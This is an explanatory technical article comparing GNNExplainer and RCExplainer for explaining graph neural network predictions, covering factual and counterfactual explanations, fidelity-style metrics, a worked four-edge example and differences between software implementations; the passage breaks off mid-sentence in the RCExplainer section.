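# GNNExplainer and RCExplainer: how they explain graph neural networks, and what benchmark comparisons show

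## What it means to explain the classification of a node

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that operates on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Molecules, social networks and collections of papers that cite one another can all be represented as graphs. GNNs often predict well, but they output only class probabilities, which don't show which parts of the graph were responsible for the prediction. An explainer is a method that selects those parts for one prediction of a trained model.

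Researchers still compare newer explainers with GNNExplainer and RCExplainer. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced the older method, which looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to keep the prediction. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) objected that deleting such a part need not change the prediction, and they built RCExplainer to find edges whose deletion does. The two methods therefore differ in what counts as an explanation, and a single node with four links can illustrate the difference.

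### How a GNN classifies a paper

In a citation graph, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has a feature vector, which typically records which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. CiteSeer, a common test graph, has 3,312 papers, 4,732 links and 3,703 features. The task is to sort the papers into six classes, and a GNN that does this is called a node classifier.

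It works in layers, and Ying and colleagues split each layer into three steps. The network computes a message for each pair of linked nodes, aggregates the messages that arrive at a node, and updates that node's representation with the result:

$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N(i)\}), \qquad h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

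Here $h_i^{l}$ is the representation of node $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^{0}$ is its feature vector; $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours; and $r_{ij}$ is the kind of link between $i$ and $j$. This scheme is called message passing, and GNN architectures differ mainly in how they define the three functions. A graph convolutional network (GCN), for instance, multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is the number of links a node has, plus one for itself. A graph attention network learns these weights instead. After the last layer, a softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the most probable class.

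After one layer a paper's representation depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers on their neighbours as well. In a GNN with $k$ layers, a paper receives no messages from papers more than $k$ links away. The part of the graph within that distance is the node's computation graph. Ying and colleagues observe that the computation graph and its features contain all the information available to the model. With the model held fixed, an explanation can therefore select only from these edges and features.

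Most explainers choose edges because, as Bajaj and colleagues argue, a GNN makes decisions by aggregating messages that travel along edges, so edges reveal more of its logic than nodes do. GNNExplainer can also select features. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) tested both options on CiteSeer, allowing GNNExplainer five edges in one experiment and sixty features in another. In both cases, each explanation applies to a single prediction. An edge can be essential to the class of one paper and irrelevant to the class of a neighboring paper. Ying and colleagues therefore rejected using a network's attention weights as explanations, since those weights stay the same whichever node is being explained.

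### Keeping the prediction and changing it

Suppose a paper P has four links, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a one-layer model classifies P by adding up the messages from these links. P's own words contribute nothing. Links *a* and *b* contribute +3 each to class A, and links *c* and *d* contribute −1 each. The model predicts A when the sum is positive and B otherwise. Here the sum is 4, so the model predicts A, and the task is to explain why.

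One answer is a factual explanation: the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the whole graph. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, a benchmark study of explainers, write it as an optimisation problem, where $\Phi$ is the model, $G$ the input graph (for a node, its computation graph) and $|E(G')|$ the number of edges in a candidate subgraph:

$$G_S = \arg\min_{G' \subseteq G,\; \Phi(G') = \Phi(G)} |E(G')|$$

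For P, either link *a* or link *b* alone gives +3 and keeps class A. These are two equally good explanations of one link each, and they have no link in common.

The other answer is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest edit that changes the prediction:

$$G^{*} = \arg\min_{G' :\; \Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)} \mathrm{dist}(G, G')$$

The distance usually counts edited edges. Edits could also include new edges or altered features, but RCExplainer only deletes edges, as the survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) points out. With more than two classes, a user can also ask for the smallest edit that leads to a particular class. For P, deleting *a* leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the class is still A. Deleting both *a* and *b* leaves −2 and changes the class to B. No other deletion of one or two edges does that, so the counterfactual explanation is the pair *a* and *b*.

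The counterfactual explanation is larger than the factual one here only because P has more support for class A than it needs. Suppose the model required a sum above 3.5 instead of above 0. The full sum of 4 would still give A, but link *a* alone would no longer be enough. The smallest factual explanation would be *a* and *b* together, and deleting either one would flip the class. So a factual explanation can omit relevant evidence when the evidence is redundant, and a counterfactual explanation can omit it when the prediction needs several pieces at once. Tan and colleagues illustrate the second situation with a molecule that a GNN classes as mutagenic because of a nitrobenzene group. Deleting three edges breaks the group and flips the prediction, but those three edges do not show what the group is.

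The same definitions also fail to distinguish a counterfactual from an adversarial attack on a GNN, which also looks for a small edit that flips the output. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), who present another method based on deleting edges in *CF-GNNExplainer*, distinguish the two by intent, since an attack is meant to fool the model and a counterfactual to explain it. Because intent does not appear in the formula, they also check whether the deleted edges are ones that ought to matter, which is possible only where someone knows the right answer in advance.

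### Finding an explanation

P has only 16 possible subsets of edges, so a computer can try them all. The number doubles with each additional edge, so explainers have to approximate for large computation graphs. GNNExplainer and RCExplainer both use an edge mask, which assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1, and keep the edges with high values. This does not guarantee the smallest set, which the definitions require. Users of GNNExplainer commonly set the number of edges to keep.

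Kosan and colleagues class GNNExplainer as transductive, meaning that it optimises a new mask from scratch for every prediction. RCExplainer is inductive, meaning that it trains one small network on many cases and then applies it to new ones without further training. (Both terms are also used in a separate sense, for how GNNs themselves learn.) The transductive approach can fit each case closely, but it has to repeat the optimisation every time. On a dataset of molecules, Bajaj and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per explanation for GNNExplainer and 0.01 seconds for RCExplainer, excluding RCExplainer's training time. GNNExplainer also starts each optimisation from a random mask, so for paper P, one run might settle on *a* and the next on *b*, and both would be right.

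### Scoring an explanation

Two simple experiments test an explanation $S$. One keeps only the edges in $S$ and runs the model again, and the other deletes the edges in $S$ and runs the model on what remains. The retention score measures how well the prediction survives the first experiment, and the deletion score how much it changes in the second. In label form, both are shares of the $N$ predictions under study:

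$$\text{retention} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi(G^i_S) = \Phi(G^i)\}, \qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi(G^i \setminus S^i) \neq \Phi(G^i)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in braces holds and for 0 when it does not. Higher is better for both. In probability form, both scores become drops in $p_i$, the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

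$$\text{retention drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p_i(G^i) - p_i(G^i_S)\big), \qquad \text{deletion drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p_i(G^i) - p_i(G^i \setminus S^i)\big)$$

A good explanation now has a *low* retention drop and a high deletion drop. Its size is the number of edges it contains, $|S|$, and its sparsity is $1 - |S|/|E|$, the share of edges it leaves out.

Let the probability of A for paper P be $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the sum. The full graph has a sum of 4, so its probability of A is 0.982. The scores of some possible explanations are as follows.

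| Explanation | Size | Sparsity | Retention (label) | Retention drop | Deletion (label) | Deletion drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.251 |
| *a*, *b* | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.016 | 1 | 0.863 |
| *a*, *c* | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.101 | 0 | 0.101 |
| *c*, *d* | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.863 | 0 | −0.016 |
| all four | 4 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.482 |

Link *a* is a perfect factual explanation, but its deletion score in label form is zero. The pair *a* and *b* has a negative retention drop because the model is more confident of A without the two opposing links than it was on the full graph. The whole graph explains nothing but gets the highest possible score in both label columns, a point Tan and colleagues make about retention. A score therefore means little without the size or sparsity at which it was measured.

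The measured effect of deleting a link also depends on whether we track the predicted label or its probability. Links *a* and *b* are identical, and deleting each one lowers the sum by 3. If *a* is deleted first, the label stays the same, and it changes only when *b* is deleted too. The probability falls by 0.251 with the first deletion and by a further 0.612 with the second.

Some authors merge the two scores into one number. Tan and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the label forms, which is 0 for *a* alone and 1 for the pair. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a similar "characterization score" for the probability forms, which is 0.40 for *a* alone and 0.93 for the pair. The pair scores higher in both versions because a high score requires an explanation to be necessary as well as sufficient, although *a* alone is still the shortest sufficient reason.

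"Deleting" a link can mean removing it from the graph or leaving it in place and setting its message to zero. For a plain sum, as with P, the two give the same result. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that they can differ in a GCN, because removing a link changes the degrees and therefore the weights of the remaining links.

Stability, finally, compares two explanations $S$ and $S'$ of the same prediction, for example from two runs of one explainer. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either:

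$$J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

The similarity between *a* and *b* is 0, the worst possible value, even though both are perfect factual explanations. If the user allows two edges instead of one, a good explainer returns *a* and *b* every time, and the similarity rises to 1. So low stability can mean either that the explainer is erratic or that the prediction has several good explanations and the size limit allows only one.

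### One name, several scores

Published work rarely uses the names "retention" and "deletion". In the most common convention, fidelity-plus is the effect of deleting the explanation, where high is good, and fidelity-minus is the loss when only the explanation remains, where low is good. But *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) uses the plus sign for keeping the edges and the minus sign for removing them. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) first uses fidelity-plus for the change after removing important parts, then defines it as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction.

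The words "fidelity" and "sufficiency" are just as easy to misread when used alone. The table below also includes *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) and *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains the alarms of a GNN-based intrusion detector.

| Work | Term | What it measures | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj and colleagues | fidelity | drop in confidence after deleting the explanation | high |
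| Lucic and colleagues | fidelity | share of nodes that keep their class after the deletion | low |
| Kakkad and colleagues | fidelity | loss of accuracy when only the explanation remains | low |
| Kosan and colleagues, factual explainers | sufficiency | share of cases that keep their class on the explanation alone | high |
| Kosan and colleagues, counterfactual explainers | sufficiency | share of cases that keep their class after the edit | low |
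| *PROVEX* | sufficiency | drop in probability when only the explanation remains | low |

The two rows for Kosan and colleagues are the easiest to misread because their benchmark uses "sufficiency" in both, but higher is better in one and lower is better in the other. A counterfactual explainer returns an edited graph and succeeds if the edit changes the class. Suppose it deletes only *a* from P's links. The class stays A, so sufficiency is 1 and the explainer has failed. If it deletes both *a* and *b*, the class changes, so sufficiency is 0 and the explainer has succeeded.

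Kakkad and colleagues also compare the model's output with the *true* class rather than the class it originally predicted. This makes no difference when the prediction is correct. But suppose P belongs to class B, so the model is wrong. An explanation consisting of *c* and *d* would then change the model's output to the correct class and score −1, the best possible score (lower is better), even though those two links are evidence *against* the prediction being explained.

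### Faithful to the model, or convincing to a person

All of these scores except stability test an explanation against the model. Whether the explanation looks right to a human reader is a separate property that researchers often call plausibility. They usually score it by comparing the explanation with an answer that people marked or planted beforehand. Suppose *a* leads to a classic paper in P's own field, while *b* leads to a paper on another subject that happens to use vocabulary resembling class A. A person would accept *a* and reject *b*, but the model gives them equal weight, as do the retention and deletion scores.

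*QGShap* (2025) treats this as a weakness of fidelity because the score can stay high while an explainer picks the wrong nodes, so it adds a Jaccard comparison with the known answer. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) relies mainly on human-annotated explanations, arguing that a low fidelity score may only reflect that the model handles graphs with missing parts badly. That criticism is fair, but agreement with human annotations cannot replace fidelity. If the model does use *b*, an explainer that omits it to match what people expect fails at part of what Ying and colleagues wanted explainers to do, which was to help find a model's systematic mistakes.

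Even when the goal is only to explain the model, a subgraph that is enough to determine the class can leave out other causes of the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes a minimal subgraph of this kind from a faithful explanation, which shows all possible causes, and proves that on some tasks the minimal subgraph is not faithful at all. This can happen with link *a*, which is sufficient for the prediction, yet changing it alone does not change the prediction, and an explanation that shows only *a* does not reveal that *b* exists.

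For citation graphs, the choice between the two standards is mostly theoretical, because nobody has marked which citations ought to decide the class of a CiteSeer paper. Lucic and colleagues looked for real node-classification data with known correct explanations, found none, and used artificial graphs instead. Comparisons on citation graphs therefore have to rely on retention, deletion, size and stability.

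## How GNNExplainer finds an explanation (2019)

By 2019, researchers had several ways to explain a neural network's prediction, but most were designed for networks that do not operate on graphs. One method fit a simple surrogate model, such as a linear formula or a set of rules, to imitate the network around a single prediction. Another computed gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. Some GNNs also had attention weights, which users could read as a rough guide to each edge's importance.

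Ying and colleagues considered all three unsuited to graphs. Surrogate models don't account for the links between nodes, and simple ones add up a separate contribution from each input. Such a sum can't show that, in some tasks, an edge matters only when another path completes a cycle with it. Attention weights exist only in certain architectures, are the same for every node, and differ from layer to layer, so the team had to average them over all layers to use them as a baseline.

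They objected that gradients can be misleading when an output is saturated, meaning that it is so close to its limit that small changes barely affect it. For paper P, the example with four links, removing link *a* would lower the probability of class A by about 0.053 judging by the gradient, but the actual drop is 0.251. The problem is worse for edges because an edge is either present or absent, while a gradient measures only the effect of weakening it slightly.

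GNNExplainer still uses gradients, but to search for an explanation. It weakens many edges at once, runs the model on the weakened graph, and adjusts the edge weights step by step until a small part of the graph supports the prediction.

### From mutual information to a loss

The method starts from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the predicted class, $G_S$ a subgraph of the computation graph, and $X_S$ the features of its nodes. The best explanation is the subgraph that maximises

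$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

subject to a limit on its size. $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally probable. The first term is the entropy of the original prediction. Because the model is already trained and does not change, this term is a constant, and maximising the difference is the same as minimising the second term, the conditional entropy:

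$$H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} P_\Phi(c \mid G_S, X_S)\,\log P_\Phi(c \mid G_S, X_S)$$

Conditional entropy is low whenever the model is certain of *any* class, so minimising it doesn't necessarily maximise the probability of the class originally predicted, although Ying and colleagues conclude that in effect it does. If P keeps only links *c* and *d*, the model predicts B with an entropy of 0.365. If P keeps *a*, *c* and *d*, the model predicts A, as it did originally, but the entropy is 0.582. Minimising entropy would therefore select the first subgraph over the second, even though it gives the wrong class. The method's final loss corrects this.

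First, though, the search has to become feasible. A computation graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subgraphs, so GNNExplainer replaces the choice among them with a probability for each edge. It treats $G_S$ as a random graph in which edge $(j,k)$ appears with probability $A_S[j,k]$, independently of all other edges. This independence assumption is called a mean-field approximation. Written out in full, the probability of a particular subgraph is

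$$P(G_S) = \prod_{(j,k) \in G_S} A_S[j,k] \prod_{(j,k) \in G_c \setminus G_S} \big(1 - A_S[j,k]\big)$$

where $G_c$ is the computation graph. The task is now to find the edge probabilities that give the lowest conditional entropy on average.

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Ying and colleagues' paper objected to the independence assumption because an explanation may consist of either one pair of edges or another. P has the same problem, since its two smallest factual explanations are "*a*" and "*b*". Independent probabilities can't represent "either *a* or *b* but not both". If both probabilities are 0.5, a quarter of the sampled graphs contain both links and another quarter contain neither.

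Averaging over all these graphs would still take too long, so the method runs the model once, on the average graph, in which each edge has its probability as a fractional weight:

$$\min_{\mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\, H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \min_{\mathcal{G}}\; H\big(Y \mid \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X_S\big)$$

Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to the function of an average. The inequality requires the function to be convex, or bowl-shaped, which they acknowledge neural networks are not. They defend the step with their experiments, in which the simplified objective often led to good explanations.

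The paper describes the new expression as an upper bound on the old one, but for a convex function Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound. Minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the original quantity is small. For P, suppose *a* and *b* have probability 0.5 and the other two links have probability 0. The entropy on the average graph is 0.191, while the average entropy over the possible graphs is 0.273, because some of them contain no links. The reviewer who questioned independence also pointed out that nobody had measured how closely the approximation follows the original objective.

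The last change deals with the class. GNNExplainer replaces entropy with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of one chosen class $y$:

$$\min_{M}\; -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbf{1}[y = c]\,\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\; X = X_c\big)$$

Here $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph, which has a 1 for each edge, $X_c$ contains its node features, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts each number to a weight between 0 and 1. With this loss, the subgraph *a*, *c*, *d* scores 0.313 and the subgraph *c*, *d* scores 2.127, so the two are now in the right order. The chosen class is normally the one the model predicted. Users who want to know what would lead the model to the correct class can enter the true class instead.

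*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that when a node's score is a plain sum over its neighbours, the mutual information objective selects exactly the edges with a positive product of gradient and input. For P, those are *a* and *b*. In this setting GNNExplainer has no advantage over a suitable gradient method, so any advantage has to come from cases where edges interact or the model has several layers.

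### Keeping the mask small and sharp

The loss alone doesn't produce a compact explanation, so the method adds penalties. The size penalty is proportional to the sum of all edge weights. The entropy penalty discourages weights near 0.5 and pushes each edge towards 0 or 1. For an edge weight $w$, it uses

$$h(w) = -w \log w - (1-w)\log(1-w)$$

which is 0 at both ends and highest in the middle. Ying and colleagues gave the size penalty a weight of 0.005 and also used a penalty based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from a graph's links and node degrees, with a weight of 0.5. They kept the same penalty weights in all experiments.

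The size penalty of 0.005 is weak. For P, keeping only *a* gives a total loss of 0.054, while keeping *a* and *b* gives 0.012, so the method prefers the pair even though one link is enough. It returns a single link only if the user raises the penalty or limits the number of links.

The following pseudocode explains the prediction for one node. It follows the implementation in DGL, a software library for GNNs, with a final step for selecting edges and features:

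```
input: trained model, node v, number of layers k,
       edges to keep K_M, features to keep K_F

G, X = k-hop computation graph of v, and its node features
y    = class that the model predicts for v on G, X
M    = a random number near 0 for each edge in G
F    = a random number near 0 for each feature

repeat 100 times:
    w = sigmoid(M)                  # edge weights
    f = sigmoid(F)                  # feature weights
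    p = model's probability of y for v,
        with edge weights w and features X * f
    loss = -log(p)
           + 0.005 * sum(w) + 1.0 * mean(h(w))
           + 1.0 * mean(f)  + 0.1 * mean(h(f))
    adjust M and F by one gradient step to lower the loss

return the K_M edges with the highest w
       and the K_F features with the highest f
```

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Ying and colleagues ran between 100 and 300 steps per explanation and considered this efficient because their computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes. But these steps must be repeated for every prediction, and *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, calls the computation prohibitive for the very large biological graphs in that field.

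The final cut also depends on a chosen size, $K_M$. In the original experiments, the team used the highest threshold that left at least $K_M$ elements and kept the connected piece containing the explained node. They set $K_M$ to the size of the known answer on artificial graphs and to 10 on real ones. One reviewer of Ying and colleagues' paper called the threshold arbitrary and asked how it affected the compared methods. Another worried that a small limit would force the explainer to return mostly direct neighbours, so that the explanation would reflect the limit more than the model. This reviewer also asked whether $K_M$ counts nodes or edges, and the published text still mentions both.

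### Selecting features

Along with the edge mask, GNNExplainer can learn a feature mask, which has one value per feature and is shared by all nodes in the explanation. In CiteSeer, where the nodes are papers, the mask has one value for each word in the vocabulary. It can show that a word matters somewhere in the neighbourhood, but not in which papers.

Setting a feature to zero to see whether the prediction suffers doesn't work when the feature is already zero. Suppose a model assigns a paper to computer science because the word "protein" is absent. The feature's value is 0, so multiplying it by any mask value leaves it at 0. The probability doesn't change, and the word appears irrelevant.

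The remedy that Ying and colleagues chose is to replace a hidden feature with a typical value. They draw a random vector $Z$ from the values that each feature takes among the nodes, and compute

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

where every entry of $F$ lies between 0 and 1. When a feature's mask value is 1, the formula returns the original value, and when it is 0, the formula returns the random one. If 30 percent of the papers contain "protein", hiding the word now inserts it in about 30 percent of the draws. The model's confidence drops in those cases, so the optimisation learns to keep the feature. The formula also lets gradients reach $F$ despite the random draws.

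Neither DGL nor PyTorch Geometric, another widely used library, includes this remedy. PyTorch Geometric's source code multiplies the features by the mask, as the pseudocode above does. With these implementations, a missing word can't show up as a reason for a prediction, which matters for citation graphs because most papers lack most of the words in the vocabulary.

### What the user receives

For a node classifier, GNNExplainer outputs a weighted subgraph and a list of feature weights. An example in DGL's documentation explains a one-layer model's prediction for one node of Cora, a citation graph. The result is a subgraph of four nodes and twelve directed edges, a weight for each edge, and a weight for each word feature. Seven edges have weights above 0.8 and the other five are below 0.15, so the important and unimportant edges appear clearly separated.

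At least three of the seven highly weighted edges have no influence on the prediction. In a one-layer model, only edges that lead directly into the explained node can affect its prediction, and a graph of four nodes has at most four of these, even if the node has a link to itself. The entropy penalty probably caused the high weights, because it applies to every edge and pushes edges that don't affect the prediction towards 0 or 1, depending on their random starting values. The size penalty is too weak here to bring such edges down to 0.

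Similar caution applies to the feature weights. The six printed in the documentation are all between 0.26 and 0.31. If a feature had no effect on the prediction, its weight would start near 0.5 and the penalties alone would lower it to about 0.27 after 100 steps. Differences in the random starting values could account for most of the spread.

PyTorch Geometric avoids the problem with the edges by checking the gradients in the first step, before it applies any penalties. It drops every edge whose gradient is zero, since such an edge has no effect on the output. The libraries differ in other ways too:

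| | Original experiments | PyTorch Geometric | DGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100–300 | 100 by default | 100 by default |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Laplacian penalty | yes | no | no |
| Hidden features | random typical values | multiplied by the mask | multiplied by the mask |
| Feature mask | shared by all nodes | shared, or separate for each node | shared by all nodes |
| Edges without influence | expected to drop out | removed after the first step | remain in the output |

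The node-classification example in PyTorch Geometric's tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses a separate feature mask for each node, so copying it gives a different kind of feature explanation from the one in the 2019 paper. A third library, DIG, sets both edge penalties to 0.001 by default, which makes its entropy penalty a thousand times weaker than in the other two libraries.

The same settings can have different effects on different graphs because PyTorch Geometric and DGL sum the size penalty over all edges but average the entropy penalty. The size penalty therefore becomes relatively stronger as the computation graph grows. PyTorch Geometric's documentation advises users to adjust the size penalty to the average number of edges per node. A benchmark that reports results for "GNNExplainer" without naming the library and the penalties leaves out information that can affect the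 scores.

### Different answers for one prediction

The random starting mask affects the result because the loss can have several low points. Suppose a user explaining P raises the size penalty from 0.005 to 0.1 to get a shorter explanation. Keeping only *a* or only *b* now gives a loss of 0.149. Halfway between these two masks, with both links at 0.5, the loss is 0.495, mostly because of the entropy penalty. Keeping both links gives 0.202, which is also a low point, since any small change to the mask increases the loss. Gradient descent moves downhill from the starting mask, so a run that starts close to one of these solutions is not pulled toward another.

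P's model is so simple that the entropy penalty alone creates the separate low points. A GNN with several layers can add more low points of its own.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, give a real example of GNNExplainer's explanation changing between runs. They trained a GNN to classify the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges. In one sentence, which the dataset labels positive, the writer concedes that a film won't win any Academy Awards but predicts that it will win some hearts. GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another, though the second phrase comes from the part about what the film won't win.

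They attribute this to the objective, which checks only whether a subgraph leads to the same output. Several subgraphs can do so, and some may do it for reasons unrelated to the original prediction, for instance because a sentence with most of its edges missing looks unlike anything in the training data. Their extended study, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), names random initialisation as the reason repeated runs disagree, and finds that the top six edges differ greatly from one run to the next. The review *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* also lists this as a key issue for the method.

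For P, this disagreement is harmless, and a second run can even help by revealing the other link. For the film review, at least one of the two answers is probably misleading. A user who runs the method only once can't tell whether their case is like P or like the film review.

### From one node to a whole class

Ying and colleagues also wanted to explain why a model assigns a group of nodes to the same class. Their procedure averages the embeddings (the final representations) of all nodes in the class and chooses the node closest to that average as a reference. It then explains the reference node and several others separately, and aligns the others' explanations with the reference node's.

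Alignment means finding which node in one small graph corresponds to which node in another. If $A_v$ and $X_v$ are the adjacency matrix and features of one explanation, and $A^{*}$ and $X^{*}$ are those of the reference, the method looks for a matrix $P$ of soft correspondences that minimises

$$|P^{T} A_v P - A^{*}| + |P^{T} X_v - X^{*}|$$

The first term compares links and the second compares features. After aligning the explanations, the method takes the median of each edge weight, so a few unusual cases have little effect. The resulting graph is the class prototype.

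The team tried this with ten explanations at a time. For mutagenic molecules, the prototype contained the NO₂ group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms), which chemists associate with mutagenicity. They described the procedure as a first proposal and wrote that differences between neighbourhoods make alignment difficult. Alignment is likely to be harder for citation graphs, because papers in one field need not share a citation pattern the way molecules in one class can share a chemical group. The GNNExplainer classes in DGL and PyTorch Geometric explain individual predictions and do not build prototypes.

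### Molecules and Reddit threads

On artificial graphs with planted answers, GNNExplainer was more accurate than gradients and attention weights. The 2019 paper also has two case studies on real data. Both involve classifying whole graphs, for which the method learns a mask over the entire graph.

One dataset contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Ying and colleagues call it MUTAG in the paper and Mutagenicity in their code repository. In the examples shown, GNNExplainer selected a carbon ring together with the groups NH₂ and NO₂, both known to be mutagenic. The gradient and attention baselines missed the ring. The feature mask highlighted carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen.

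The other dataset consists of 2,000 Reddit threads. Nodes are users, an edge means one user replied to another, and the model distinguishes question-and-answer forums from discussion forums. For question-and-answer threads, the explanations showed two or three users connected to many others, which fits a thread where a few experts answer most of the questions. For discussions, they showed tree-like patterns of replies.

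These results are plausible but weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Ying and colleagues present a handful of examples and judge them by whether they match what people know about chemistry or Reddit. They do not report retention or deletion scores. One reviewer asked for quantitative results on real data. Another asked for a test of how much each penalty contributed, more tests of the feature mask, and an example in which the method helps someone understand a wrong prediction. The last request was especially apt because the paper presents finding model errors as one of the method's main uses. The published version has no such example and no experiment on a citation graph.

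### Removing the explanation

When Ying and colleagues introduce their objective, they say that a node or edge is a good counterfactual explanation if removing it strongly lowers the probability of the predicted class. But their loss has no term for this. At each step, the method runs the model on the weighted explanation, and never on the rest of the graph with the explanation removed.

So if the user allows only one link for P, GNNExplainer returns *a* or *b*, even though deleting that link alone would not change the class.

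## How RCExplainer finds an explanation (2021)

Bajaj and colleagues criticized GNNExplainer and most other explainers of the time for two reasons. First, deleting the explanation need not change the prediction, as with link *a*. Second, an explainer that fits a separate explanation to each input can pick up noise in that input, so a slight change to the graph can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same.

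They therefore aim to find, for a given trained model and graph, a small set of edges $S$ that meets two requirements. Deleting $S$ should cause the largest drop in the model's confidence, and $S$ should stay the same when random noise disturbs the graph's edges and features. The first requirement is weaker than the definition of a counterfactual explanation given earlier, because a large drop in confidence can still leave the class unchanged.

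RCExplainer (RC stands for "robust counterfactual") meets the second requirement by learning from many graphs at once. It first works out which regions of the model's embedding space belong to each class, then trains one small network to find edges that keep a graph inside its region.

*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a different method, RC-Explainer, whose name differs only by a hyphen. It uses reinforcement learning to build a subgraph one edge at a time, with a reward based on how much each new edge adds to those already chosen. In one mutagenic molecule, a single nitrogen–oxygen bond gives a probability of 0.72 for the predicted class, and both bonds of the NO₂ group together give 0.95. RC-Explainer does not use decision regions or search for deletions that change the class, so its results are not evidence about RCExplainer.

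### Finding the boundaries between classes

Bajaj and colleagues split a GNN into two parts. The convolution layers, $\phi_{gc}$, turn a graph into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the whole graph. The remaining layers, $\phi_{fc}$, turn the embedding into a score for each class. If these layers use an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they are piecewise linear, meaning they apply different linear formulas in different regions of the embedding space. The boundaries between classes then consist of flat pieces, which are line segments in two dimensions and pieces of planes in three.

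Listing all these boundaries is impractical, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. RCExplainer samples some of them instead. It takes a training graph $G$ with embedding $\alpha = \phi_{gc}(G)$, looks at the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, and extends that gap linearly to the point where it would reach zero:

$$\mathbf{w} = \nabla_{\alpha}\big(\mathrm{max}_1\,\phi_{fc}(\alpha) - \mathrm{max}_2\,\phi_{fc}(\alpha)\big), \qquad b = \mathrm{max}_1\,\phi_{fc}(\alpha) - \mathrm{max}_2\,\phi_{fc}(\alpha) - \mathbf{w}^{\top}\alpha$$

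The boundary is the set of points $\mathbf{x}$ where $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b = 0$.

For example, a model with two-dimensional embeddings $(x_1, x_2)$ might score three classes as 0 for A, $1 - x_1$ for B and $1 - x_2$ for C. It predicts A whenever both coordinates are above 1. A graph at (3, 2) has the scores 0, −2 and −1, so the runner-up is C and the gap is $x_2 - 1$. The gradient of the gap is (0, 1) and $b$ is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives the boundary $x_2 = 1$. A second graph at (2, 4) has B as its runner-up, which gives the boundary $x_1 = 1$.

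The calculation is exact here because the scores are linear. Bajaj and colleagues describe the output of $\phi_{fc}$ as a probability distribution, but probabilities are not linear even when the scores are. An implementation therefore has to compute the gap between scores before applying the softmax to get the true boundaries.

In the experiments, RCExplainer sampled 50 boundaries per class. On BA-Community, an artificial graph, the deletion score improved as the number of boundaries rose from 10 to 50, then levelled off.

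### Building decision regions

A set of boundaries cuts the embedding space into convex pieces. RCExplainer looks for a piece that contains many training graphs of one predicted class and as few others as possible. Let $n(\mathcal{P})$ be the number of graphs of the class inside the best piece formed by the boundaries in $\mathcal{P}$, and $m(\mathcal{P})$ the number of graphs of other classes in the same piece. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for solving every case exactly is known, so RCExplainer adds boundaries greedily. Each time, it picks the boundary $h$ with the lowest value of

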